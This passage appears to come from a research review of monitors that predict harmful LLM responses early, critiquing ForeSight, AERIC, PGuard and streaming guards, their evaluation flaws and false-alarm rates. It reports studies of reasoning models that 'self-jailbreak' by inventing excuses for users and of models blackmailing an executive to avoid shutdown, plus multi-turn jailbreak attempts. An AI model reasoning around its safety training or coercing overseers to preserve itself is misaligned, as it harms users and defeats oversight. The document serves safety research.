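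Llama gave harmful responses more often, so its results are more reliable. On HarmEval, the same arithmetic gives 27 catches among 34 harmful responses and 11 false alarms among 52 harmless ones.

### Did ForeSight beat the text?

Wang and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain predictive information that neither the prompt nor the earliest words reveal. Their comparisons with text don't establish this. They trained RoBERTa on the first ten tokens of the reply without the request, whereas the hidden states reflect both the request and the reply. The paper states that the other text classifiers also received the request, but according to the instructions printed in the appendix, they would see only the start of the reply and should prefer "harmless" if it was ambiguous. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same labels, with both the request and the first token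 of the reply as text.

The researchers also argue that the first token adds information beyond the prompt, because ForeSight's classifier did worse on the hidden state before that token. But they had trained the classifier on states after the first token, and it might have done as well on the earlier states if they had retrained it on those.

ForeSight did worse on collections it had not been trained on. Its average F1 was 52 for Llama and 63 for Qwen when it was trained on one collection and predicted harm in the other four, compared with 73 and 77 when the training and test data came from the same collection. It still did better than the three other trained methods. Its lowest score was 42, for Llama with WildJailbreak as the training data. A detector that flagged nothing would score about 37 on the same targets. Much of what the classifier learns therefore seems to be specific to the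 kind of request in its training data.

### AERIC: harm within the next sixteen tokens

*AERIC* (2026) is a monitor for harm that no single phrase reveals, such as unsafe medical advice in a polite and supportive reply. It updates its score at every token using hidden states that the model already computes, so it adds only 2.3% to generation time. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the boundary detector described earlier, adds 79% in the same test.

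AERIC forecasts over a short horizon. In its training data, annotators have marked the point where harm begins. If that point is token o, the correct label at token t is 1 when

0 ≤ o − t ≤ 16

and 0 otherwise. A linear probe learns to predict this label and gives a hazard score, f_t. A second probe gives a score c_t for signs of a safe and supportive reply, because emotional language alone can look dangerous. A third score, r_t, measures how far the hidden state has moved from the prompt's in an unsafe direction, which the probe learns from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. AERIC adds these up and smooths the result:

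g_t = f_t − αc_t + βr_t

m_t = 0.3g_t + 0.7m_t−1

Here α and β are weights chosen on development data, and the monitor raises an alarm when m_t reaches a threshold. The training data contain mostly explicit harm, while the two main tests, DiaSafety and Harmful Advice, contain implicit harm. The table shows the AUC for each version of AERIC with Qwen3-8B.

| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
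| Hazard score only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support scores | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three scores | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.683 | 0.822 |

AERIC's full monitor slightly outperforms Qwen3Guard-Stream, but little of that advantage comes from the hazard score, the only score trained to look ahead. Alone, the hazard score matches Qwen3Guard-Stream on one test and falls well behind on the other. Most of the improvement on Harmful Advice comes from recognising supportive replies. These AUC values also use the final score after the complete response, so they measure how well AERIC recognises harm, not how early.

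A separate test measured how early each monitor raised an alarm. Qwen3-8B, instructed not to refuse, answered 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64.4% of the requests, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But the two monitors used different thresholds. AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe responses in its calibration data, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its built-in "unsafe" verdict. The test included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how often AERIC would interrupt responses to them.

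AERIC raised an alarm within eight tokens for 57.5% of the requests, about nine-tenths of those it flagged within 64 tokens. Eight tokens rarely contain much content, so AERIC may have detected the request or the model's readiness to comply rather than the reply becoming harmful.

A longer stretch of text does improve prediction in models that reason before they answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) compared ways of predicting harm from the hidden states of seven models as they reasoned. Predictions from the last token alone scored 20.5 points lower on average than predictions that combined the highest values from the whole reasoning trace. The useful signs seem to appear at different points in the reasoning, so a method that uses one fixed token can miss them. The longer trace may also contain openly harmful text, which would make prediction easier.

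### Does the model know how its response will end?

A successful probe shows that something in the hidden states correlates with the outcome, but the probe may have detected only the type of request, not what the model will do. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones in a base model and in two versions with different safety training. The probes separated the requests well in all three models, although the models' responses differed in safety. The paper concludes that good separation doesn't show whether the features the probes detect affect the response.

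In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at the 16th layer distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946, but it could not predict whether the model would give a harmful answer. The experimenters changed whether the model ran one later layer while it processed the prompt. This turned six safe refusals into harmful answers and left 170 other refusals unchanged. The change affected only computation after the 16th layer, so the probe would have given the same reading with or without it.

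Recognising a harmful request is a poor way to predict whether the response will be harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models and labelled the prompt and response separately. The two labels agreed in only 50.5% of the pairs. Models often refuse harmful requests, at rates that vary by model.

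ForeSight arguably goes further, because its prompts came from collections of harmful, toxic or manipulative requests. Its classifier had to identify which of these requests the model would answer, not just separate harmful requests from everyday ones. It could still do this by learning which topics the model usually refuses, or by detecting a refusal that begins with the first token. Both would be useful for prediction, but neither would help much with a cascade, where the risk is still low at the start. The errors that Wang and colleagues describe fit this explanation. False alarms often came from sensitive requests that got safe replies, while missed cases included requests framed as role-play and harmful answers with warnings and disclaimers.

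To test whether a probe uses information particular to one model, researchers can train another probe to make the same predictions from a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes this test for predicting whether answers are correct. It divides the information in a hidden state into a public part, which any model could get from the question, and a private part, such as whether this model recalled a fact. If a probe on model B predicts model A's mistakes as well as a probe on model A does, the public part is probably enough. The same comparison for harm would show whether ForeSight needs Qwen's own hidden states to predict Qwen's responses. Testing whether those states reveal the outcome in advance would also require different responses to the same request.

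Saying that a model "knows" the outcome also suggests that this information influences what it does. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the hidden state after the first token and letting the model continue. When they moved the state away from the direction that their classifier associates with harm, the share of harmful responses fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. Moving it the other way raised the share to 81.5%. An edit in a random direction lowered the share to 74.4%, about half of the original reduction, so the remaining 4.4 percentage points can be attributed to the learned direction.

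Even that difference may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with very small groups, such as 23 out of 29 before the edit and 21 out of 30 after it. With groups that small, the difference would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The classifier's harm score also fell after the edit, from 0.43 to 0.34, but this is weak evidence because the edit moved the state along a direction taken from that classifier. The experiment is compatible with the direction having a causal role, but it does little to establish that.

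A probe can also score well on a test without preventing much harm, if it mostly flags requests the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares the requests flagged by monitors, including two probes on hidden states, with how the model answers each request over eight attempts. It finds that the monitors mostly catch requests the model already refuses.

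### What it takes to use a probe

Running a probe takes almost no compute, but it requires access to the model's hidden states, which most commercial providers don't expose. A provider can monitor its own model this way, but an outside company has to use the text or, where available, token probabilities, as ProbGuard does.

Each model also needs its own probe, because hidden states differ in size and the same position in the vector means different things in different models. Even a retrained probe may not work as well on another model. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) trained probes to warn that a model was about to fall into a repetition loop. The probes warned in time for more than half of the loops in Apertus and Llama, but in Mistral most alarms came after the loop had begun. The Mistral probes still detected 99% of the loops eventually, so their high detection rate didn't show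 that most alarms were late.

Training is quick. ForeSight takes less than an hour on four graphics processors, and Ashok and May often needed fewer than 1,000 examples. Collecting enough harmful responses is harder. Qwen3-8B's 550 responses to HarmEval prompts included only nine that all the judges called harmful. One of these was in the test set, which left eight for training and validation. The safer a model is, the more of its responses a developer has to sample and label to get enough harmful examples to train a probe.

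## Do early warnings foresee harm or only recognise it quickly?

Several monitors raise an alarm when a harmful response is only a few words long. They may be forecasting harm that the text does not yet contain, but the response may also be harmful from its first sentence, or the request alone may be enough to predict the outcome. Published tests rarely separate these explanations, although only forecasting would help with a cascade.

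### How boundary detectors learn where harm begins

The training data for a boundary detector must mark where the harm begins. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such dataset, FineHarm, built from about 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model labelled each sentence harmful or harmless, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. This method takes little effort but is crude, since a word such as "kitchen" counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence.

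They used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate model that reads the prompt and scores each token of the response. During training, a second classifier judges the complete response. If c is its probability of harm and m is the highest score of any single token, training adds the penalty

−log(1 − c + cm)

The penalty is large when the response looks harmful but no token does. It is meant to make the token scores reflect what comes later, but a high score on the last token lowers the penalty as much as a high score on the first, so it doesn't reward early warnings.

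In use, the monitor stops a response after counting k harmful tokens, where k is between 1 and 10. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, was between 95.6% and 97.9% for three sizes of the monitor. When it flagged a harmful response, it had processed only 18% of the response on average.

By that point, a typical harmful response would already contain about 25 harmful words. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so the first 18% is about 75 words. About a third of the words in these responses are labelled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly. The monitor could therefore be this fast by recognising harmful words as they appear. One example hints that it may also foresee harm. A response calls poaching illegal, then says "However" and offers a guide to it. Li and colleagues report that the monitor detects such turning points, but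 they don't measure how often it raises an alarm before the harm appears.

To label the boundary for Qwen3Guard-Stream from sampled continuations, its developers set two conditions for a token, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*:

1. At least 85% of the continuations after it are unsafe or controversial.
2. A large language model that sees only the text up to that token calls it unsafe.

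The boundary is the first token that meets both conditions. The first condition, a future risk of at least 85%, would produce a forecasting label on its own. The developers added the second because a harmless token can have mostly unsafe continuations, and they did not want to label such a token unsafe. As a result, a prefix that is certain to end in harm but contains none yet gets the label "safe", and training teaches the monitor not to flag it.

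*PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, presents a monitor that scores each token using the hidden states of the model it protects. Of the unsafe responses it detected, the monitor flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length and 92.3% within the first fifth. These figures exclude the unsafe responses it missed. A monitor that detected 80% of unsafe responses and flagged 86.3% of those within the first tenth would flag only 69% of all unsafe responses that early. The analysis also excludes harmless responses, so it doesn't show how many of those PGuard would have flagged just as early.

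### When the first sentence is already harmful

The test that compared the timing of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream included 813 harmful responses. In 91% of them, the first sentence is the one marked unsafe, as Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote. Only about 73 begin harmlessly, so most of the test cases are not cascades.

A monitor that raised an alarm at the second token of every response, whatever the text, would be on time for all 813 responses in the timing test. Its alarm would fall inside the marked sentence about 91% of the time, compared with 86% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It would also stop every harmless response, but the test doesn't measure this because it contains only harmful ones.

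StreamGuard raised an alarm on time in about 753 of the responses, counting alarms raised during the unsafe sentence itself. That is only about 13 more than the number of responses whose first sentence is unsafe. To look for foresight, the researchers would need to report how often the monitor raised an alarm before the unsafe sentence in the other 73 responses, where the unsafe sentence comes later.

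Even those alarms could be caused by the user's request. In one published example, the user asks about a method of self-harm. The first sentence of the response gives general facts, and the second becomes unsafe. An alarm during the first sentence would come before the harm, but the request alone would be enough to trigger it.

### Recognising the request

FineHarm contains 12,837 harmful responses, and all but 160 of them answer harmful prompts. We can therefore calculate how well a monitor would do if it ignored the response and flagged every answer to a harmful prompt. The table compares this rule, applied to the whole collection, with two systems that Li and colleagues tested on a tenth of it.

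| Method | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every response to a harmful prompt | 67.5% | 98.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on complete responses and used on partial ones | 67.9% | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion parameters | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.5% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful responses that trigger one. The Qwen classifier's results are almost identical to the rule's. The classifier may have flagged nearly every response to a harmful prompt, although the totals can't prove that it flagged the same responses as the rule.

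The Streaming Content Monitor does much better, so it must use the response. But the harmless answers to harmful prompts presumably include many refusals, which open with the same few words, so a monitor could separate most harmless answers from harmful ones by checking whether the response opens with a refusal. An uncensored model also wrote some of the harmful responses, and a monitor may recognise them by that model's style.

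Signs of refusal are available even before the response begins. *Prefix Probing* (2025) classifies requests by comparing how likely the model is to open with typical refusals and with typical agreements:

score = average log-probability of refusal openings − average log-probability of agreement openings

A high score marks the request as harmful. A monitor that reads hidden states can use similar information from the first token. In one version of PGuard, the score for the response even starts from the same summary of the request that the monitor uses to judge it.

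As with ForeSight, neither cue helps when a harmless request gradually leads to a harmful response. FineHarm has 160 harmful responses to harmless prompts, so its test set would contain only about 16 of them.

### A test that would isolate foresight

A predictor can have a high overall AUC even if it cannot tell which responses to the same prompt will be harmful. Suppose a test contains 1,000 responses to each of two prompts, one with a 1% risk of a harmful response and the other with a 90% risk. A predictor that scores each response by its prompt's risk has an AUC of 0.95 over all 2,000 responses. Within either prompt, its AUC is exactly 0.5 because every response gets the same score.

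A test of foresight therefore has to compare responses to the same prompt:

1. Choose prompts that sometimes get harmful responses and sometimes harmless ones from the same model. Include everyday requests.
2. Sample many responses to each prompt, and cut each one at a point where it contains neither harm nor a refusal.
3. Sample many continuations from every remaining prefix, and have the judge label them to estimate the future risk.
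4. For each prompt separately, compare the monitor's scores with these risks and with the scores of a predictor that sees only the prompt.

Sampling many continuations of one prefix tests calibration, because the monitor's score should equal the share of continuations that end in harm. Comparing different prefixes for the same prompt tests whether the monitor can distinguish dangerous openings from safe ones. In the earlier example of a prompt with a 2% risk, a perfect forecaster would have an AUC of 0.96 after the opening, while a monitor that recognised only the request would still have an AUC of 0.5.

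The closest published work covers only parts of this test on harmful text, though a study that runs all of it may exist. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, seven models each answered about 6,000 prompts once. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts and all seven did to only 18, leaving 491 with mixed outcomes.

The researchers trained five classifiers on prompts with complete responses, then tested them on prompts with partial responses. They measured AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036 on this data. Four classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the full response. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 0.05 to 0.885. With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response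 scores.

So the response adds information about the outcome, and most of it comes early. But the first 30% may already contain harm or a refusal. The mixed outcomes also come from different models, and a classifier might recognise their writing styles. That could help it predict the outcome, because the Gemma models gave harmful responses more than twice as often as the Llama models. The prompt-only scores may also be too low, because the researchers did not train any classifier on prompts alone.

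Other studies include other parts of the test. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) samples four answers to each prompt and compares predictors that use only the prompt with a classifier applied to each answer. This shows how much information the answer adds, but the classifier uses text that the model has already generated, so it does not forecast. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies attacks hidden in the output of software tools. It compares each attack with a matching clean version, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the surrounding conversation. It also tests a simple word-count classifier. A test of early warnings could similarly pair harmful and harmless continuations of the same conversation.

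Suitable prompts are not hard to find among harmful requests. For another experiment, the developers of Qwen3Guard had Qwen3-4B answer each harmful request eight times and kept only the requests with mixed outcomes. That left 6,700 training samples without reasoning and 13,700 with it. Finding suitable prompts among everyday requests would take far more sampling, because harmful responses to them are rare.

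### Few alarms are right when harm is rare

Suppose 100 of a million responses are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms and 95 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. If π is the base rate, s the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

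πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table shows how this share depends on the false-alarm rate when the monitor always catches 95 of the 100 harmful responses.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.94% | 19,398 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.12% | 1,200 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

*PGuard* measured the rates of 0.12% and 1.94% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The first is for responses in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and the second is for responses in WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The Streaming Content Monitor flagged 1.5% of the Alpaca responses and 9.1% of the WildChat responses. PGuard itself flagged 0.14% to 0.24% on Alpaca and 4.4% to 5.4% on WildChat. All these rates count every flag as a false alarm, so the WildChat rates are too high if some of those responses are harmful.

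Precision on a test set can be much higher than precision in deployment if harmful responses are rarer there. In the experiment with seven models, 3.6% of the test responses were harmful, and 75% of Llama Guard's alarms were correct, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. If its error rates stayed the same but only one response in 10,000 were harmful, 0.8% of its alarms would be correct.

Monitoring every token creates more chances for a false alarm. According to *NExT-Guard* (2026), the usual way to score streaming monitors is to count a response as flagged unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, it would interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of requiring two unsafe tokens in a row would prevent almost all false alarms caused by independent errors. The rule helps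 less in practice because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts, so a monitor is likely to get them wrong together.

### Choosing a threshold

A 50% score from a monitor doesn't necessarily mean a 50% risk. If half of the training responses were harmful, the score reflects that base rate. When only the base rate changes, the odds of harm change in proportion:

deployment odds = test odds × (deployment base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

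On a test where half the responses are harmful, a correct score of 99% means the odds of harm are 99 to 1. When one response in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.0099 to 1, or a risk of just under 1%.

Default thresholds can therefore be badly wrong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe requests at their default threshold of 50%, without validating it on any data. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Choosing a threshold using normal traffic is safer. The study of prompt injection did this by allowing alarms on 1% of normal tool outputs, but even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high when harm is rare.

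A developer also has to decide how many interruptions are acceptable for each harmful response prevented. If a missed harmful response costs H and a needless interruption costs F, stopping is worthwhile when

risk > F / (F + H)

If missing a harmful response is 1,000 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one, the threshold is about 0.1%. In the example of a million responses, the monitor interrupts about 105 harmless responses for each harmful one it catches. That could be acceptable if the monitor is meant to catch instructions for making a weapon, but not if it is meant to catch mild rudeness.

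Raising the Streaming Content Monitor's threshold k from 1 to 10 increased precision on FineHarm from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. Given FineHarm's mix of responses, the false-alarm rate must have fallen from about 15% to 1.5%. Among a million responses with 100 harmful ones, the higher threshold would miss eight more harmful responses but avoid around 135,000 false alarms. Choosing a threshold by its F1 score on FineHarm would not reflect this tradeoff, because 44% of the responses there are harmful.

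Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

### Stopping, resampling or checking further

A false alarm does less damage if the system writes a new response instead of refusing. With the monitor in the example, the system would generate only about 1% more responses, and most users would notice at most a delay. But if a harmless request sounds dangerous, the new response may trigger the same false alarm.

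Resampling works well against harmful responses only if the prompt's risk is low. The next table shows how often the user receives a harmful response with the same monitor, which misses 5% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It assumes that the monitor's errors are independent from one sample to the next.

| Risk of the prompt | Stop at the first alarm | Resample once, then stop | Resample until there is no alarm |
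|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 49% |

With a very risky prompt, every resample is another chance of a harmful response that the monitor misses. A second alarm is therefore a good reason to stop resampling.

The risk also depends on how far back the system goes. In the earlier example, restarting from the prompt brings the risk back to 2%, but keeping the risky opening leaves it at 20%. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests a method called CARE, which holds back up to 40 tokens, deletes text when the monitor raises an alarm and guides the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five retries. The share of safe responses from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and the average extra wait was about 70 tokens. Nearly all the test prompts were harmful, so the result provides little evidence about resampling for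 everyday requests.

The system could also send each flagged response to a slower, more accurate monitor. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep 90 of the 95 correct alarms. In practice, two monitors often make the same mistakes. In *PGuard*, the first monitor flagged 0.215% of the responses to Alpaca prompts, and a second monitor that reasons before deciding reduced this to 0.056%, a roughly fourfold reduction compared with the hundredfold reduction expected from independent mistakes. The second monitor also can't catch harmful responses that the first one missed.

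A second check can also cancel a correct forecast. If it tests only whether the text so far is harmful, it will clear a prefix that contains no harm yet, even if nearly every continuation would be harmful. The system could instead finish the response without showing it to the user, or sample several continuations. Sampling 16 continuations for each of the 10,000 alarms would add about 160,000 continuations to the million responses, far fewer than sampling after every token would add.

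## Does risk also build up over long reasoning, conversations and agent runs?

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, a conversation can last for dozens of turns, and an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) can take many steps on one task. In each case, earlier output has more opportunity to influence later output than in a short response.

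Longer runs also give harm more chances to occur even when the model's earlier output doesn't influence what follows, as with the twenty independent sentences in the earlier example. The task, the user's messages and the length of the text can raise the chance of harm too, and most studies of long runs don't separate these causes from the effect of the model's own output.

### Predicting the answer from unfinished reasoning

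Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open reasoning models in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* Developers had built these models by training safety-trained models further on maths and science, which weakens refusals. The reasoning about a harmful request often includes a statement that the request is illegal, followed by a plan to answer it anyway, so a reader can't easily tell whether the model will answer or refuse.

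The researchers cut each piece of reasoning after every sentence and had the model write a final answer from each cut. A judge labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The researchers then used a linear probe to predict each label from the hidden state at the end of the last sentence before the cut. The table shows F1 scores for s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after 500 tokens of reasoning on three collections of harmful requests. The scores are for detecting safe answers, which were rarer than unsafe ones. The first row is calculated from the share of safe answers in each collection.

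| Predictor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every answer safe | 42.5 | 39.2 | 49.7 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the reasoning text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Each collection's own harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe did much better than the text readers, which were often little better than calling everything safe. In a smaller test of 60 cases, it also beat GPT-4.1 and computer science students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

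The probe's advantage is less clear on AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. For two other models, the best text classifier scored 53.2 and 61.1, while the probe scored 52.7 and 54.2. Part of the gap in F1 may therefore come from how the thresholds were set, since the harm classifiers were designed to judge finished answers and the probe learned its threshold from this task.

Chan and colleagues also tested predictions made before the reasoning was complete. After 30 to 40 sentences, probes had F1 scores of about 50 to 60 for answers that came 50 sentences later. After at most five sentences, the scores were only 35 to 40, roughly the same as calling everything safe. Probes trained only on complete reasoning made better early predictions than probes trained to look ahead. The researchers conclude that the outcome is often settled early in the reasoning and that the rest elaborates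 on it. They estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning.

The F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. This means only that less remained undecided, not that the risk rose. All the requests were harmful, and the starting score of 50 suggests that the request itself supplied some of the information. Sampling many answers from each cut would have shown how the risk changed, but the method sampled only one.

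### Models that reason their way out of refusing

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, examined the reasoning of such models when they comply and found that it often contains an invented excuse for the user. If the user asks how to steal customers' credit card details, for example, the reasoning may include the assumption that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggests this. They use the term "self-jailbreaking" for reasoning that gets around the model's own safety training without any trick by the user.

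On the 313 requests from StrongREJECT, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, according to GPT-5's labels, which agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 examples. The reasoning models could still recognise harm, classifying 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly.

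To test whether these sentences have any effect, Yong and Bach regenerated the sentence in 102 cases until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking, keeping everything before it the same. They then compared two signals in the hidden states, one associated with compliance and one with representing the request as harmful.

| Sentence | Change in compliance signal | Change in perceived harm |
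|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but weaker evidence that they cause harmful answers, because the comparison doesn't include how often each version led to a harmful answer. In a separate test, the researchers pushed the hidden states back towards perceived harm just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the model refused more often. This shows that the internal signal affects refusals, but the same push might produce refusals after any sentence.

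These models were also very likely to comply before they had reasoned at all. At the end of the prompt, the compliance signal was already strongly positive in s1.1-7B but strongly negative in the model it was built from. Because the risk was 60% or more at the start, few of the harmful answers can count as cascades. At least 40% of the harmful answers had no self-jailbreaking sentence to explain them. But reasoning probably adds some risk. Yong and Bach cite an earlier finding that such models become much safer when forced to answer without it.

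Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data brought the refusal rate above 95%. The retrained model still made excuses for users in about 37% of the cases where it answered safely. An excuse in the reasoning therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the answer is safe, and its effect depends on how likely the model already is to comply.

### Resampling the steps of an argument

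A sentence that looks decisive may have no influence on what the model does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured a sentence's influence by removing it, letting the model continue from that point many times, and comparing the outcomes. In the test scenario, a model reads emails in a fictional office and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 examples of reasoning that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

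Removing a sentence is harder than it sounds because models often express the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed away, and counted how many attempts this took. They defined the importance of a sentence S as

KL[p(outcome | the idea in S never appears) ‖ p(outcome | S is present)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare models before and after safety training.

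Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, while sentences that planned the threat were harder to remove and had a larger effect. At least in this scenario, a monitor that looked only for talk of self-preservation would miss the more influential sentences.

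Macar and colleagues also found that inserting a handwritten sentence of doubt into the reasoning, or one copied from another model, usually had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some models they eliminated blackmail. The handwritten and copied sentences often fitted the reasoning badly, and the model ignored them or soon overwrote them. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that supplies text from another source, including the harmful openings used to test shallow safety alignment.

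Another of their experiments shows how influence accumulates. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then followed three steps:

1. Cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn.
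2. Attach the part before the cut to the same question without the hint.
3. Sample 100 continuations and count how many give the hinted answer.

The share usually grew gradually as the researchers included more of the biased reasoning, with no single sentence responsible. Some growth was inevitable because they had selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, but it could have come in sudden jumps, like those at forking tokens in some shorter responses. It may have been gradual because the hint slightly influenced many choices, including which facts the model recalled and whether it stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in the hinted reasoning.

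The hint was gone when the model wrote the continuations, so the bias could only have reached them through the earlier reasoning. This is self-conditioning, although it led to a wrong answer rather than a harmful one.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

In a conversation, future risk also depends on what the user will say. Risk may rise because of the model's earlier replies or because the user asks for something worse each time. Research on persona drift, a model's gradual departure from its intended character, mostly concerns conversations in which nobody is trying to cause harm.

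*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this drift along a direction in the hidden states that separates the usual assistant character from others. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per subject with Qwen 3 32B. The model stayed close to its usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further away when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. The simulated users weren't trying to break the model's safety training. Their messages differed between subjects, so much of the drift could have come from the subject rather than the model's own replies.

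Experiments without a human or simulated user rule out that explanation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one possible cause is dilution, in which the system prompt may lose influence as the rest of the conversation grows. Dilution could happen whatever the added text contained, so the resulting drift would be an effect of length rather than self-conditioning.

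*ContextEcho* (2026) reports a more varied pattern in long coding sessions with 23 models. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter summary did not reliably undo the drift, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. But the models were continuing sessions that another system had produced, so it remains untested how far each would drift on its own output, which is the case that matters for a cascade.

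Drift of this kind is also different from harm, since a model can become less formal or claim a different identity and still refuse dangerous requests. A study of harm would have to track the share of harmful replies while keeping the user messages the same and changing only what the model had said before.

### Early warnings in conversations

Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, deal with a harm that can develop without any toxic words, such as a chatbot that keeps reinforcing a child's distress. Their system, GAUGE, looks at the probability that the model gives to each word in an emotion dictionary, whether or not it writes that word. If r_k is the list of log-probabilities at token k, GAUGE averages over the response and compares the result with a pattern λ learned from harmful and safe dialogues:

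z = (r_1 + … + r_T) / T

score = cos(λ, z)

The cosine is high when the emotional pattern of the response resembles the harmful one. On DiaSafety, the dataset of context-dependent harm also used to test AERIC, the best version of GAUGE had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. The signal is modest, and it isn't a forecast because the score uses the complete response. The score also doesn't track how a conversation changes over several turns, although GAUGE is meant to help detect gradual escalation.

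GAUGE's F1 on the same test was 0.64. HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier with an AUC near chance, had an F1 of 0.63. If 46% of the dialogues were harmful, flagging all of them would give about the same score. In another test, on requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE missed 18 of 299 cases and Llama Guard missed 291. The test had no harmless requests, so a system that flagged nearly everything would have done just as well as GAUGE. Park, Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" can score high because it contains words for negative emotions.

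In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) had one model play a user who tried to lead another model to a harmful answer within eight turns. They turned every message into a vector, so that each conversation became a path, and described each path by features such as its length and how direct it was. A classifier learned from 7,525 conversations to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, with an AUC of 0.99.

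Nearly all of this success came from counting turns. Failed attempts always ran to the eighth turn, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. Ozmen and Majumdar noticed this and repeated the test on the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that lasted that long. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and with only the first two turns it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, which looks for harmful content, had an AUC of 0.57 after six turns and 0.49 after four.

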